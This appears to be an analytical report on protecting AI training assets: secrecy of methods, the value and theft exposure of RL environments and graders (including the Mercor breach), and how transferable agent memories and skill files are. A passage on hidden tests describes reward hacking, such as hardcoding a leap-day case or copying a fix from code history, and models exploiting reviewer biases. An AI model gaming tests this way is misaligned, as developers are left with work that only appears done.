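A stolen nuclear weapon also can't be copied, whereas someone who steals a model's weights can run as many copies as their chips allow. So although the nuclear record is a good guide to whether keeping ideas secret works, it understates the importance of guarding the finished product.

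If training became cheap, chips would no longer be much of a barrier. Newcomers would still need time to gain practical skill, but probably not much. A failed nuclear test uses up plutonium that took years to make, whereas a group with the ten chips that Byrnes imagines could afford 26 failed two-week training runs in a year for at most $260,000, and would learn something from each.

Skill also tends to get built into tools. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a way of copying DNA. At first a laboratory needed a technician with "golden hands" to do it, and now it buys a machine. With software, one person who gets a method working can share the program with everyone the same day.

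The supply of chips would still limit a state that wanted to run thousands of agents. But a small group that needed only a few capable ones would probably face no physical constraint comparable to the difficulty of getting plutonium, which limited who could build nuclear weapons. Secrecy would then be the only barrier, which it never was for nuclear weapons.

### When secrecy gains useful time

The previous section calculated a developer's average lead from the time before a method leaks and the time before a rival rediscovers it. The number of people who know the method can be added to that calculation. Suppose that a method known to 1,000 people takes an average of 18 months to leak, and that the risk falls in proportion when fewer people know it. The average lead, in months, is then:

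| Average time to rediscovery | 1,000 people know | 100 people know | 10 people know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 12 months | 7.2 | 11.3 | 11.9 |
| 48 months | 13.1 | 37.9 | 46.8 |

Limiting how many people know a method gains almost nothing if rivals will find it on their own in three months. If they would need four years, cutting the number of people who know it from 1,000 to 100 keeps it secret about 25 months longer, and cutting it to ten adds only nine more months. This favours simple need-to-know rules over the most extreme measures, at least against accidental leaks and departing staff.

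The figures for ten people are probably too optimistic for any method that a capable state intelligence service knows about and badly wants. Los Alamos housed its scientists on a guarded site in wartime, much as ISL5 might require, and Fuchs still gave the Soviet Union the bomb's design a month before the first test. Scientists there could discuss one another's work fairly freely, so the case is better evidence about isolation than about compartments.

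How long rediscovery takes depends partly on what outsiders can see, as the example of o1 showed. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment likewise said that one of their main advantages was knowing that a bomb was possible. A developer can avoid giving rivals such a hint by keeping a new system private, but it gives up revenue while it does so.

How long a method stays secret also depends on how close rivals already are. Companies working on similar models, with similar staff and much the same published research, will often be months from the same idea. Secrecy could last longer for an approach that few others are pursuing, which may be true of Byrnes's brain-like algorithm. A small team could keep the method to itself quite easily at first, but after a public demonstration, a great many groups could afford to look for it. Secrecy could gain the team most of its extra time before the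 demonstration, so the team would need its compartments in place while the idea still looked unpromising to everyone else.

For most methods, a developer could stop at ISL2, where secrecy is little burden. Formal compartments make sense for the few methods that hardly anyone knows, that leave no trace in the product and that no rival is close to finding. Once a rival has matched one of these methods, the developer should lift the restrictions on it, because they would keep slowing the developer's own research without protecting anything.

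## Training environments, graders and private data as things worth stealing

A developer with a good reinforcement learning method still needs tasks for its model to practise on and a way to score the attempts. DeepSeek published the method behind R1, for instance, but anyone who copies it has to find suitable tasks. Leading developers now spend heavily on such tasks, and outside contractors do much of the work of creating them.

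### How a model learns from a task

A reinforcement learning environment is a simulated workplace for a model. It determines what the model can do, such as run code, click buttons or search documents, and what happens when it does. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers for Epoch AI's newsletter. In their terms, a task consists of a prompt and a grader, the program or model that scores the result. Training repeats four steps:

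1. The training software starts a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of the environment, and gives the model the prompt.
2. The model makes many separate attempts, each in a fresh copy.
3. The grader scores every attempt.
4. The training software adjusts the model's weights to make the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely.

In a hypothetical coding task, a program that handles dates crashes when someone enters 29 February 2024. The prompt describes the crash and asks for a fix. The sandbox contains the code from just before a human engineer fixed the bug, along with the tools an engineer would use. The model reads the files, changes some lines, runs the program and submits its work.

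The grader then runs tests that the model hasn't seen. Some failed before the fix and should now pass, including one that enters 29 February 2024. Others passed before and should still pass if the model hasn't broken anything else. An attempt scores 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

Hidden tests are hard to write well. If the only new test enters 29 February 2024, a model can get full marks by adding a special case for that date. It might also find the engineer's fix in the code's saved history and copy it. Getting a high score without doing the task is called reward hacking, and Barber and Denain's interviewees considered resistance to it the most important sign of quality. The builder of this task would have to test other leap years, delete the history containing the fix and then look for other ways to cheat. One founder said the process takes "many many iterations".

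Even widely used tests contain mistakes. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 硅星人, reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a public set of coding tasks, and that a check of 138 of its tasks found serious faults in 59.4 per cent.

Tasks also have to be the right difficulty because, as with R1, a model learns nothing if every attempt gets the same score. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent. At 2 per cent, a model has a 73 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts.

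One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70 per cent of the time. But a task too easy for the leading developer's model may be the right difficulty for a rival's weaker one. A stolen collection of tasks could therefore stay useful to the thief after its owner had stopped using it.

### Reward models and rubrics

A program can test whether code works, but not whether an advertisement is persuasive. To score work like advertisements, developers build a grader from human judgements.

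One way is to train a reward model, a neural network that predicts which answers people will prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually relies on one. Reviewers see two answers to the same prompt, A and B, and choose the better. The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and the difference between the scores becomes a prediction:

p(reviewer prefers A) = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(r_B − r_A)]

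If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the reward model gives a 73 per cent chance that the reviewer prefers A. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the reviewer's actual choice, so it is 0.31 if the reviewer chose A and 1.31 if the reviewer chose B. After enough comparisons, the reward model can score answers that nobody has reviewed. It also picks up the reviewers' weaknesses, such as a liking for confident prose, and a model trained against it for too long may learn to exploit them.

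The other way is to write a rubric, a list of criteria that a second model uses to score each attempt. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article, follows a contractor under the pseudonym Katya who joined a project at Mercor, a San Francisco company that hires professionals to produce training data. A few hundred people were writing questions that users might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took several hours.

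Managers referred to the customer only as "the client", so Katya never found out whose model she was helping to train. This secrecy didn't protect the material itself, because anyone who wrote or reviewed a rubric could have remembered or copied it.

Conversations with users are another kind of private data. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), which draws on leaked internal documents and real prompts, reports that people at OpenAI read real ChatGPT conversations to help improve its models. Some of these prompts can contain sensitive personal information.

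### What environments cost and who builds them

Barber and Denain gathered these prices from their interviews and from published estimates:

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a simple website for a model to practise on | About $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task | Usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Compute to train a model on one task | About $2,400 |
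| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the ordinary price |

The compute figure comes from Mechanize, a start-up that builds environments. If it is typical, developers usually spend more on training with a task than on buying it, so they have good reason to pay for quality.

The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $1,000 a task, $1 billion would buy a million tasks. Training on all of them would cost another $2.4 billion at Mechanize's figure. Barber and Denain compare Anthropic's plan with OpenAI's projected research compute for 2026, about $19 billion, and conclude that compute will remain a much larger expense than environments.

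Specialised start-ups build many of the environments. Older data companies such as Mercor, Surge and Turing also sell them, and can quickly find experts to write tasks. Some software companies work with AI developers on tasks that involve their own products. The developers also have their own teams building environments, partly to avoid paying a supplier's margin and partly to keep competitors from learning what they are training their models to do.

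Mercor has grown especially fast. It had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 per cent of it from model developers, and paid about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*). Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). In November it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion.

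Some environments are free. In August 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect opened its Environments Hub, where developers share them. Brown's talk *RL Environments at Scale* (2025) also presented the company's Verifiers library for building environments and its PRIME-RL training software. Hugging Face's *Environments* catalogue includes coding and terminal tasks that anyone can use. Training still costs money, however, and TBPN Digest's *Prime Intellect launches RL environment hub to make reinforcement learning accessible* (2025) puts the cost of a meaningful reinforcement learning run at hundreds of thousands of dollars.

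### The Mercor breach

In March 2026, a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free program that connects applications to AI services. The code collected passwords and other credentials for a few hours before it was removed. The AI startup Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Lapsus$, an extortion gang, then claimed to have taken as much as 4 terabytes of Mercor's data, and it published samples.

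In *Mercor's 4TB Data Heist*, Gupta lists the data reportedly stolen as 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about 3 terabytes of files that included video interviews and contractors' identity documents. If the claim is true, the stolen data is about four times the size of the illustrative 1-terabyte model. Under a limit of 1 gigabyte a day on outgoing data, copying it would have taken about 11 years, but a limit on a developer's own servers doesn't protect data held by its suppliers.

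It is less clear how much the thieves learned about AI training. Nolan says reports that they obtained customers' datasets and details of secret projects are unconfirmed. Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI continued its projects but began investigating whether the breach had exposed its training data, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic was also investigating. These reactions show the developers thought a serious loss was possible, but there is no public evidence that a rival has trained a model on the stolen data.

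The harm to contractors is better documented. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) reports that at least seven class-action lawsuits followed and that the exposed material included biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers. Mercor had required Katya to install monitoring software before she could start work. If such software took the screenshots, some may show the tasks people were writing, so Mercor's monitoring could have created another copy of its customers' secrets.

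### Buying what a thief would steal

Training environments do badly on concentration, the first of the four tests of a control point. A developer's tasks may sit on a supplier's servers and on the laptops of hundreds of contractors, and Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work through its platform each week. A developer could reduce the risk by keeping hidden tests on its own server and returning only scores, much as it keeps weights behind an interface, but the people who write the tests would still know what is in them.

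Theft would also be hard to detect because the files can be small. In the date example, if the program is public, a thief needs only the prompt, the hidden tests and a note of which version of the code to use. At an assumed megabyte per task, 2,000 tasks would fit in 2 gigabytes. But a reward model is a neural network, so a large one would be as slow to copy out as any other model of its size.

A rival can often get environments without stealing them, since suppliers sell the same ones to several customers. Foody (2026), who runs Mercor, says in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that large companies and developers of open models are now adopting what Mercor built for the leading laboratories. He adds that Mercor's work for each group of customers improves its work for the other. That may well be true, but it is awkward for a leading developer that wants to stay ahead.

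Chinese developers are customers too. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* summarises investigations by Forbes and ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. Forbes reported that China's six largest AI laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. That figure covers much more than environments, and it came from two entrepreneurs who attributed it to executives at Tencent and ByteDance. ChinaTalk said it had seen data indicating that Mercor sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba.

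The newsletter Roko's Basilisk reports that Mercor gets only about 2 per cent of its revenue from Chinese laboratories, but that its competitor AfterQuery gets at least $50 million a year from them. It also reports that Tencent sought data on cybersecurity and self-improving AI, although ChinaTalk hasn't established that any American company sold environments for cybersecurity or biology. Mercor's chief executive denies helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, according to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*.

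The fourth test, sufficiency, asks whether the holder can use the asset without other scarce things. Environments are useless without compute and a capable base model, but the holder can use a base model that anyone can download. Mercor reported that training Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5 on 1,928 tasks written by Mercor's specialists raised the model's success rate on 480 separate tasks from 16.11 to 27.29 per cent. Mercor had an interest in a good result, but the experiment shows why a follower would want such tasks.

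At $200 to $2,000 each, 1,928 tasks would cost between $390,000 and $3.9 million. Training on them at Mechanize's figure would cost about $4.6 million. A thief would still have to pay for the training, so would save less than half of the combined cost, and far less if the tasks were cheap. A well-funded company might benefit more from avoiding months of hiring experts and finding faults in their work. Unlike a stolen model, the tasks could also help train the thief's next model, until they became too easy for it.

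### Do followers lack ideas or tasks?

Some evidence suggests that good tasks are now harder for followers to get than good ideas. Lambert's point that good prompts are hard to get applies especially to prompts that come with carefully designed environments for later reinforcement learning. But he was talking mainly about fine-tuning, so this isn't direct evidence about the reinforcement learning stage. Epoch AI argues that companies with less compute will probably still need their own environments and reinforcement learning, however many answers they copy from a stronger model.

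The analysis firm SemiAnalysis believes that Surge sold environments to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that the environments played a major role in improving Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. If so, two leading Chinese developers overcame a shortage of tasks by buying them. No public test compares either model with a version trained without those environments, so outsiders can't tell how large the effect was.

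Interconnected, a blog whose author visited many of China's leading laboratories in 2026, links distillation to a shortage of good data. The author thinks independent companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot copied Claude's answers largely because they lacked such data, while labs inside large groups such as Alibaba could draw on data from other parts of the business. One team said it had tried Chinese data suppliers and found their work poor. The author expects these suppliers to close the gap, since making data is far easier than making advanced chips.

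By September 2026 UniPat, a Chinese data company less than a year old, was reportedly negotiating to raise money at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Alibaba and ByteDance now recruit teachers, engineers and other professionals to turn their work into training examples, paying 100 to 500 yuan (roughly $15 to $75) a task, according to Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026).

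Quality has lagged. Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) describes a 5-million-yuan order that passed through layers of subcontractors, leaving the people at the bottom with 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. The first 5 per cent of the data was carefully made and the rest was padding. Buyers have responded by training models with and without each supplier's data and blacklisting suppliers whose data doesn't help. This testing takes compute and time, so even a follower with plenty of money can't get a large, reliable collection straight away.

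Overall, the evidence supports Lambert's view for new subjects and for work that is hard to grade, where good tasks take expertise and many rounds of correction. It doesn't show that environments matter more than compute, since a company needs more compute to use more tasks.

### When AI writes the tasks

Tasks may also become much easier to produce. A model can take a working program that has good tests, break one of its functions and give the result to another model to repair. The existing tests serve as the grader, and the original code proves that a solution exists. This process can run on thousands of public programs. Mathematics problems with a single checkable answer are also easy to produce.

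Data companies already seem to rely heavily on models. Mercor says it spends three times as much on inference as on salaries (TrustList, *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*). It isn't clear how much of the inference spending goes toward making tasks, and the salary figure may not include contractor pay.

Barber and Denain's interviewees were doubtful about what AI produces without supervision. A researcher at one laboratory complained that everyone uses AI to build buggy copies of websites, which are useless for training. A researcher at a newer company worried about contractors secretly using language models instead of their own expertise. A model that writes both a task and its grader may also inadvertently leave a loophole that another model may learn to exploit.

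Coding and mathematics tasks will therefore probably lose their value as secrets first. Tasks that depend on how a hospital, a bank or a law firm really works should keep their value longer, because people who know that work have to describe it or check the result. But a model that has learned the work can help write the next set of tasks.

### The gap between two protection schemes

RAND's frameworks for weights and methods don't fully cover these assets, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave raw data out of the second. A developer that followed both could still leave some of its most expensive training material outside them:

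| Asset | Where it fits |
|---|---|
| Reward model | The weights framework, if the developer applies it to graders as well as to its main models |
| Software that runs attempts and updates the model | The methods framework |
| Rules for choosing tasks and ordering them by difficulty | The methods framework |
| Prompts, hidden tests, rubrics and experts' answers | Neither, if the developer treats them as raw data |

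The last row is open to interpretation. A rubric for judging legal advice contains much know-how, so a developer could reasonably classify its best rubrics and hidden tests as methods and protect them accordingly. ISL3 would then also require checks on the developer's suppliers, where much of this material is most exposed.

Secrecy would still be difficult, because the developer doesn't control what the experts know. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones, but they cover only the finished tasks. A lawyer who wrote those tasks can write similar ones for the next customer. Full secrecy is therefore most practical for tasks that a developer's staff write about their own work, such as AI research. Few outside contractors have the experience to write such tasks, and the resulting skill would be especially valuable to a rival.

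## What agents learn in use: memories, skill libraries and experience records

Experts who write training tasks are paid to describe their work. An agent deployed in a bank or a law firm does the same kind of work every day and can learn from how each job turns out. Where that learning is stored largely determines whether a thief would want it and whether securing the model's weights protects it.

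### Three places to keep what an agent learns

The simplest place to keep what an agent learns is a store of text or code outside the model. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan et al., 2025) describes a typical one. After each task, a language model reads the log of what the agent did and judges whether it succeeded. The model then writes a few notes on strategies to repeat if the agent succeeded, or mistakes to avoid if it failed. Each note has a title, a one-sentence description and some advice, and the software adds it to the store.

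To find the right notes later, the software converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same for the new task and compares the two lists, a and b, usually like this:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The numerator multiplies the lists number by number and adds the results, and the denominator corrects for their lengths. The notes with the highest similarity go into the model's instructions for the task, and the model's weights never change. Anyone who copies the text has the whole store, because software can recompute the embeddings.

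A skill library works in much the same way but holds procedures. Many agents now share a file format for skills. According to *EvoSkill* (2026), each skill is a folder containing a file of instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference material, and Claude Code and some third-party tools can read this format. An experience record is the raw log from which a model writes notes or skills. It is far larger but includes details that the notes leave out.

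Learning can also go into an adapter, the small file of changes that companies use to customize a model for one customer or task. An adapter leaves each table of weights, W, alone and adds a correction made from two narrow tables, B and A:

W′ = W + B × A

If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds about 67 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold about 262,000, or 0.4 per cent as many. The developer trains B and A on the customer's examples while W stays fixed, and the model applies the correction whenever that customer uses it. The file containing B and A is quick to copy, but it corrects one set of weights, so a thief without those weights gets very little from it.

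Finally, a developer can train the whole model on its agents' experience records, much as it does in post-training. The lessons then affect every answer without the model having to look anything up, and a thief has to copy the full weights file to get them. But every update takes training compute, and new training can make the model worse at things it used to do well. It is also hard to find a single fact in the weights and remove it. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) argues that this is easier with text, because people can read it and delete an entry that is wrong or that privacy law requires them to remove.

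### Giving one agent's skills to another

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of whether an agent's skills can be transferred. Its agent played Minecraft using GPT-4, whose weights the researchers couldn't change. GPT-4 proposed a task, wrote a program to carry it out, and revised the program for up to four rounds in response to error messages. If a separate check by GPT-4 confirmed that the program had worked, the agent added it to a skill library. For each later task, the agent retrieved the five most relevant programs and could use them to build new ones.

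Wang and colleagues then put the agent in a new world with no possessions and set it four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass, with three attempts at each. They set the same tasks for AutoGPT, another agent program running on GPT-4:

| Agent | Successes without the library | Successes with the library |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 0 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Voyager | 11 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

The library clearly helped AutoGPT, which had never played the game well. But Voyager without its library did far better than AutoGPT with it, so a thief would have gained more from Voyager's software than from its accumulated skills. For Voyager, the library mainly saved time, cutting the average from about 30 rounds of prompting to 19. Twelve attempts is a small sample, and because both agents ran on GPT-4, the test doesn't show whether the skills would help an agent running on a different model.

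### What agents gain from their own experience

Later experiments used tasks closer to office work. Ouyang and colleagues tested agents on working copies of websites, including an online shop and a forum. Each agent began with an empty memory store and never saw the right answers. Memory raised the success rate from 40.5 to 48.8 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7 to 53.9 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 41.7 to 46.3 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

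The model that judged the attempts was right only about 73 per cent of the time on the shopping tasks. In simulations, however, raising the judge's accuracy from 70 to 90 per cent made little difference. Notes from successes alone gave a success rate of 46.5 per cent on the shopping tasks, and adding notes from failures raised it to 49.7 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues had agents build a "playbook" of short entries, each with counts of how often it had helped or misled the agent. One copy of the model attempted a task, another looked for lessons in the attempt, and a third wrote them up as new entries. On AppWorld, a set of tasks involving everyday applications such as email, the playbook raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average score from 42.4 to 59.5. The agent learned from signals such as whether its code ran, without being given the correct answers.

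A store like this can also lose its value in a single rewrite. Zhang and colleagues tested an earlier design in which the model rewrote its entire memory after each task. One such memory reached 18,282 tokens, and the model's accuracy with it was 66.7 per cent. The next rewrite cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent the model scored with no memory. Poor feedback can also lower accuracy. On a test of labelling financial documents, a playbook built without access to the correct answers reduced accuracy from 70.7 to 67.3 per cent.

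These playbooks are cheap and quick to make. The one for the financial test cost $2.90 in tokens and took about an hour and a half. A rival with access to the same tasks would have no reason to steal them. A store is harder to recreate if it comes from work that outsiders don't have access to, such as a year spent inside one company's systems.

### How much survives a move to another model

Someone who steals a memory without the weights has to use it with a different model. The simplest way to measure the loss is to compare the moved memory with one that the receiving model built, or that researchers built for it:

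share kept = (score with moved memory − score with none) ÷ (score with own memory − score with none)

Several 2026 studies report all the necessary scores. Kim, Kang and colleagues moved coding notes between models from different companies (*Memory Transfer Learning*, 2026). *SkillOpt* (2026) tests moving skill files, which a model improves by repeated editing, from GPT-5.4 to two smaller versions. Chang, Wu and colleagues moved notes on mathematics and coding from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to a 7-billion-parameter one (*MemCollab*, 2026).

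| Study | Memory from | Used by | No memory | Moved memory | Own memory | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-5-mini | 51.5 | 51.8 | 54.3 | 11% |
| Kim and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder | GPT-5-mini | 51.5 | 52.8 | 54.3 | 46% |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek V3.2 | 48.6 | 50.1 | 51.1 | 60% |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-Coder | 40.2 | 41.3 | 41.3 | 100% |
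| *SkillOpt*, spreadsheets | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 36.1 | 45.5 | 47.5 | 82% |
| *SkillOpt*, spreadsheets | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-nano | 23.5 | 26.5 | 42.5 | 16% |
| *SkillOpt*, mathematics | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 14.7 | 19.2 | 32.8 | 25% |
| *SkillOpt*, mathematics | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-nano | 23.2 | 28.8 | 27.2 | 140% |
| Chang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-7B | 57.1 | 55.0 | 59.8 | Below zero |

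The median is 46 per cent, so a transferred memory typically brings about half the benefit of one the agent built itself. The percentages vary very widely, though, and some are calculated from very small gains. Qwen3-Coder, for example, kept the full benefit, but that was only 1.1 points.

In the last row, a stronger model's notes made a weaker model worse than it was with no notes. Chang and colleagues think such notes mix what the task requires with the habits of the model that wrote them. A thief would also struggle to pick out the good notes by reading them. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 correctly picked the more helpful of two skill files 46.4 per cent of the time overall, and only 15.8 per cent of the time when the difference was at least five points. It was right 73.8 per cent of the time after the researchers told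 it to look for features such as specific failures and their remedies. Anyone without such a checklist would have to test the files on real tasks.

Plain facts transfer between models more easily than advice. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) gave two small models, Llama and Qwen, 48 invented work histories in which the answers were random codes that neither model could have learned in training. When the models stored facts in a fixed layout, such as "project A, deadline, Friday", each could use the other's records almost perfectly. With free-form notes, accuracy depended on which model had written them. Qwen answered 47.2 per cent of questions correctly from its own notes and 33.9 per cent from Llama's, while Llama answered 37.6 per cent correctly from its own notes and 47.5 per cent from Qwen's.

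The main problem was that the notes left out necessary evidence. In a preliminary check, Llama's notes kept 64.5 per cent of it and Qwen's kept 85.6 per cent. A thief might therefore do quite well with stolen notes if the model that wrote them takes better notes than the thief's own model. However, the models were small, and the histories were artificial and tested recall more than skill.

The most worrying result involves current frontier models. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explore, Execute, Evolve*, had agents control a simulated robot arm and save what they learned as instructions and code. They then gave those skills to Kimi K3, the Moonshot model, and let it make 50 attempts with each set:

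| Skills from | Kimi K3's success rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 181 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80% | 101 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84% | 87 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 55 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94% | 52 minutes |

Kimi K3, a follower's model, nearly matched the leaders with the help of a few skill files, but each skill came from the same task it was then used on. Skills from a different task were much less reliable. They raised GPT-5.6 Sol's first-try success rate from 30 to 44 per cent but lowered Opus 5's from 60 to 56 per cent, although both models finished sooner.

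A stolen memory can be valuable to a thief who faces the same tasks as its owner, but may have little or no value otherwise. A thief who also takes the weights avoids this problem, because the memory is then used by the model that wrote it.

Raw experience records give a thief another way to make an agent's experience useful to a different model. Goyal and Ray tried to repair notes after a change of model. Rewriting the notes without the original history never recovered 90 per cent of the performance of fresh notes. With the history, Qwen reached that level in 34 of 48 cases, for about 76 cents each, but Llama ran out of space every time. Chang and colleagues had more success by comparing two models' attempts at the same problems and recording what separated good attempts from bad. That raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average from 57.1 to 71.6. Someone with stolen logs could make the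 same comparison using their own model.

A developer's logs may also contain the full reasoning that the developer hides from customers. If so, the logs would be better material for distillation than anything a copier can buy through an API, and they would also show which attempts succeeded.

### Why a bandwidth limit doesn't protect notes

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent has saved 10,000 notes of 500 tokens each, at four bytes a token:

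10,000 × 500 × 4 bytes = 20 megabytes

That is 50,000 times smaller than the 1-terabyte weights file in earlier examples. The table shows how long each kind of file would take to send out under a limit of 1 gigabyte a day. The estimate for raw logs is based on 1,000 agents, each producing 10 million tokens a day for a year.

| What the thief copies | Size | Time to copy |
|---|---|---|
| The 18,282-token memory described above | 73 kilobytes | 6 seconds |
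| 10,000 notes | 20 megabytes | 29 minutes |
| An adapter | 100 megabytes | 2.4 hours |
| The model's weights | 1 terabyte | 2.7 years |
| A year of raw logs from 1,000 agents | 14.6 terabytes | 40 years |

A limit on outbound data that makes the weights take years to steal still lets an attacker copy the notes out in half an hour. Tightening the limit wouldn't help, because it would block answers to customers long before it stopped the notes. The defender has to control who can read the notes, as with a training method.

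Raw logs are the exception, because a complete set would be larger than the weights even if a thief compressed it tenfold. But the thief could steal only the most useful part. One agent's logs for a year would come to 14.6 gigabytes, which would take about two weeks to steal. Condensing a large log into a short list of lessons makes the lessons easier to use but also much easier to steal.

### The case that experience will matter most

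If agents keep learning for years, what they learn could come to matter more than the contents of the original file. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton make this case in their essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience". They argue that a system needs data that improve as it gets stronger, which it can get by acting in the world and seeing what happens. VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web* quotes their prediction that experience will become "the dominant medium of improvement" and eventually dwarf the human data used in today's systems. They expect agents to learn in long, continuous streams instead of separate conversations.

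Dwarkesh Patel adds that copies of a model could pool what they learn, which human employees can't do. A thousand copies working for a week would gather 1,000 weeks of experience, or about 19 years. A developer with agents in every profession could combine what they learn across all of them. A thief who took only the original weights would get a capable model without that experience.

Some early evidence suggests that pooling experience helps. Kim and colleagues found that coding agents did better as their shared store grew and as it drew on more kinds of task. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), skills based on several models' experience gave an accuracy of 73.1 per cent, compared with 36.0 to 59.4 per cent for skills based on one model's. But these stores held the results of short tests. Kim and colleagues' main pool had only 431 notes, and nobody has published a comparable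 test using experience from years of real work.

### Would guarding the weights still be enough?

Silver and Sutton leave open where the experience would be stored. If a developer trains it into the main model, guarding the weights also protects the experience, and the weights become more valuable to a thief but no easier to steal. A thief might also get customers' secrets out of such a model by asking it questions, as Banerjee feared could happen with the developer's methods.

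This reply is strong but incomplete, because the developer would still have the logs it trained on and would have to delete them or guard them as carefully as the weights. There are also good reasons to keep some learning outside the weights, since text is easy to update, customers can check it, and agents can use new lessons the same day. Most likely, agents will save notes as they work, and the developer will train the most widely useful lessons into its next model. The notes would then be most valuable just before each new release.

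Another reply is that much of what an agent learns is useful in only one setting. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* describes a skill for handling PDF files that agents refined for one job role. When agents in a different role used it, their scores fell by 4.8 to 7.5 points. Similarly, *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (2026) found that notes about when to decline a question, drawn from one set of questions, didn't reliably help with another set.

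A thief would therefore gain little general capability from a single customer's store. The store may still be very useful for attacking that customer, since an agent's notes might record where a company keeps its backups or which manager approves payments without checking. A spy would want it for the same reasons as any other confidential file. Guarding it is important, but does little to stop AI capability from spreading.

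Kim and colleagues' results suggest that some lessons do transfer. Notes from one kind of programming helped with others, mostly through good habits such as checking the required format and testing a change before submitting it. Specific algorithms accounted for only 5.5 per cent of the benefit. These habits are also the easiest lessons for a rival to rediscover or for a better base model to have already.

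The remaining reply is that experience still adds little compared with a better model, and in software engineering the evidence for this is good. On the coding tasks in SWE-bench Verified, Ouyang and colleagues' memory system raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 34.2 to 38.8 per cent, while switching to Gemini 2.5 Pro without memory raised it to 54.0 per cent. Huang and colleagues tested six models on the same benchmark. Skills added an average of 0.4 to 2.9 points to each model's score, while scores without skills ranged from 33 to 68 per cent. Across the five kinds of task in their study, skills made performance worse in a quarter of the pairings between a skill's writer and its user.

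When work depends on particular procedures, a skill file can improve results more than a newer model does. In *SkillOpt*'s spreadsheet test, GPT-5.4 scored 41.4 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 41.8 without a skill file, but GPT-5.5 scored 80.7 with a good one. Across six tests, skills raised GPT-5.5's score by an average of 23.5 points. GPT-5.4-nano, the smallest model in the family, scored 42.5 per cent on spreadsheets with its own skill file, slightly more than the full GPT-5.4 without one.

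Those skills came from deliberate testing, however, rather than ordinary work. A model edited each file repeatedly after seeing scored attempts, and kept an edit only if it improved the score on separate tasks. Files that agents write without such testing can fail to help or even do harm. In *SkillsBench* (2026), skills that people had prepared added 18 to 25 points, but agents that wrote their own before starting lost 8 to 12. *Skill∞* (2026) suggests that this weakness is temporary. Its automatic method scored 60.7 per cent on the same benchmark, compared with 56.4 per cent for human-written skills and 45.5 per cent for no skills.

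The gains also shrink as models improve. In Xie and colleagues' main robot test, GPT-6 Astra eventually succeeded every time without any skills, so adding skills could only make it succeed sooner. Kimi K3 had much more to gain. A leading developer's notes may therefore be worth more to a weaker rival than to the developer itself.

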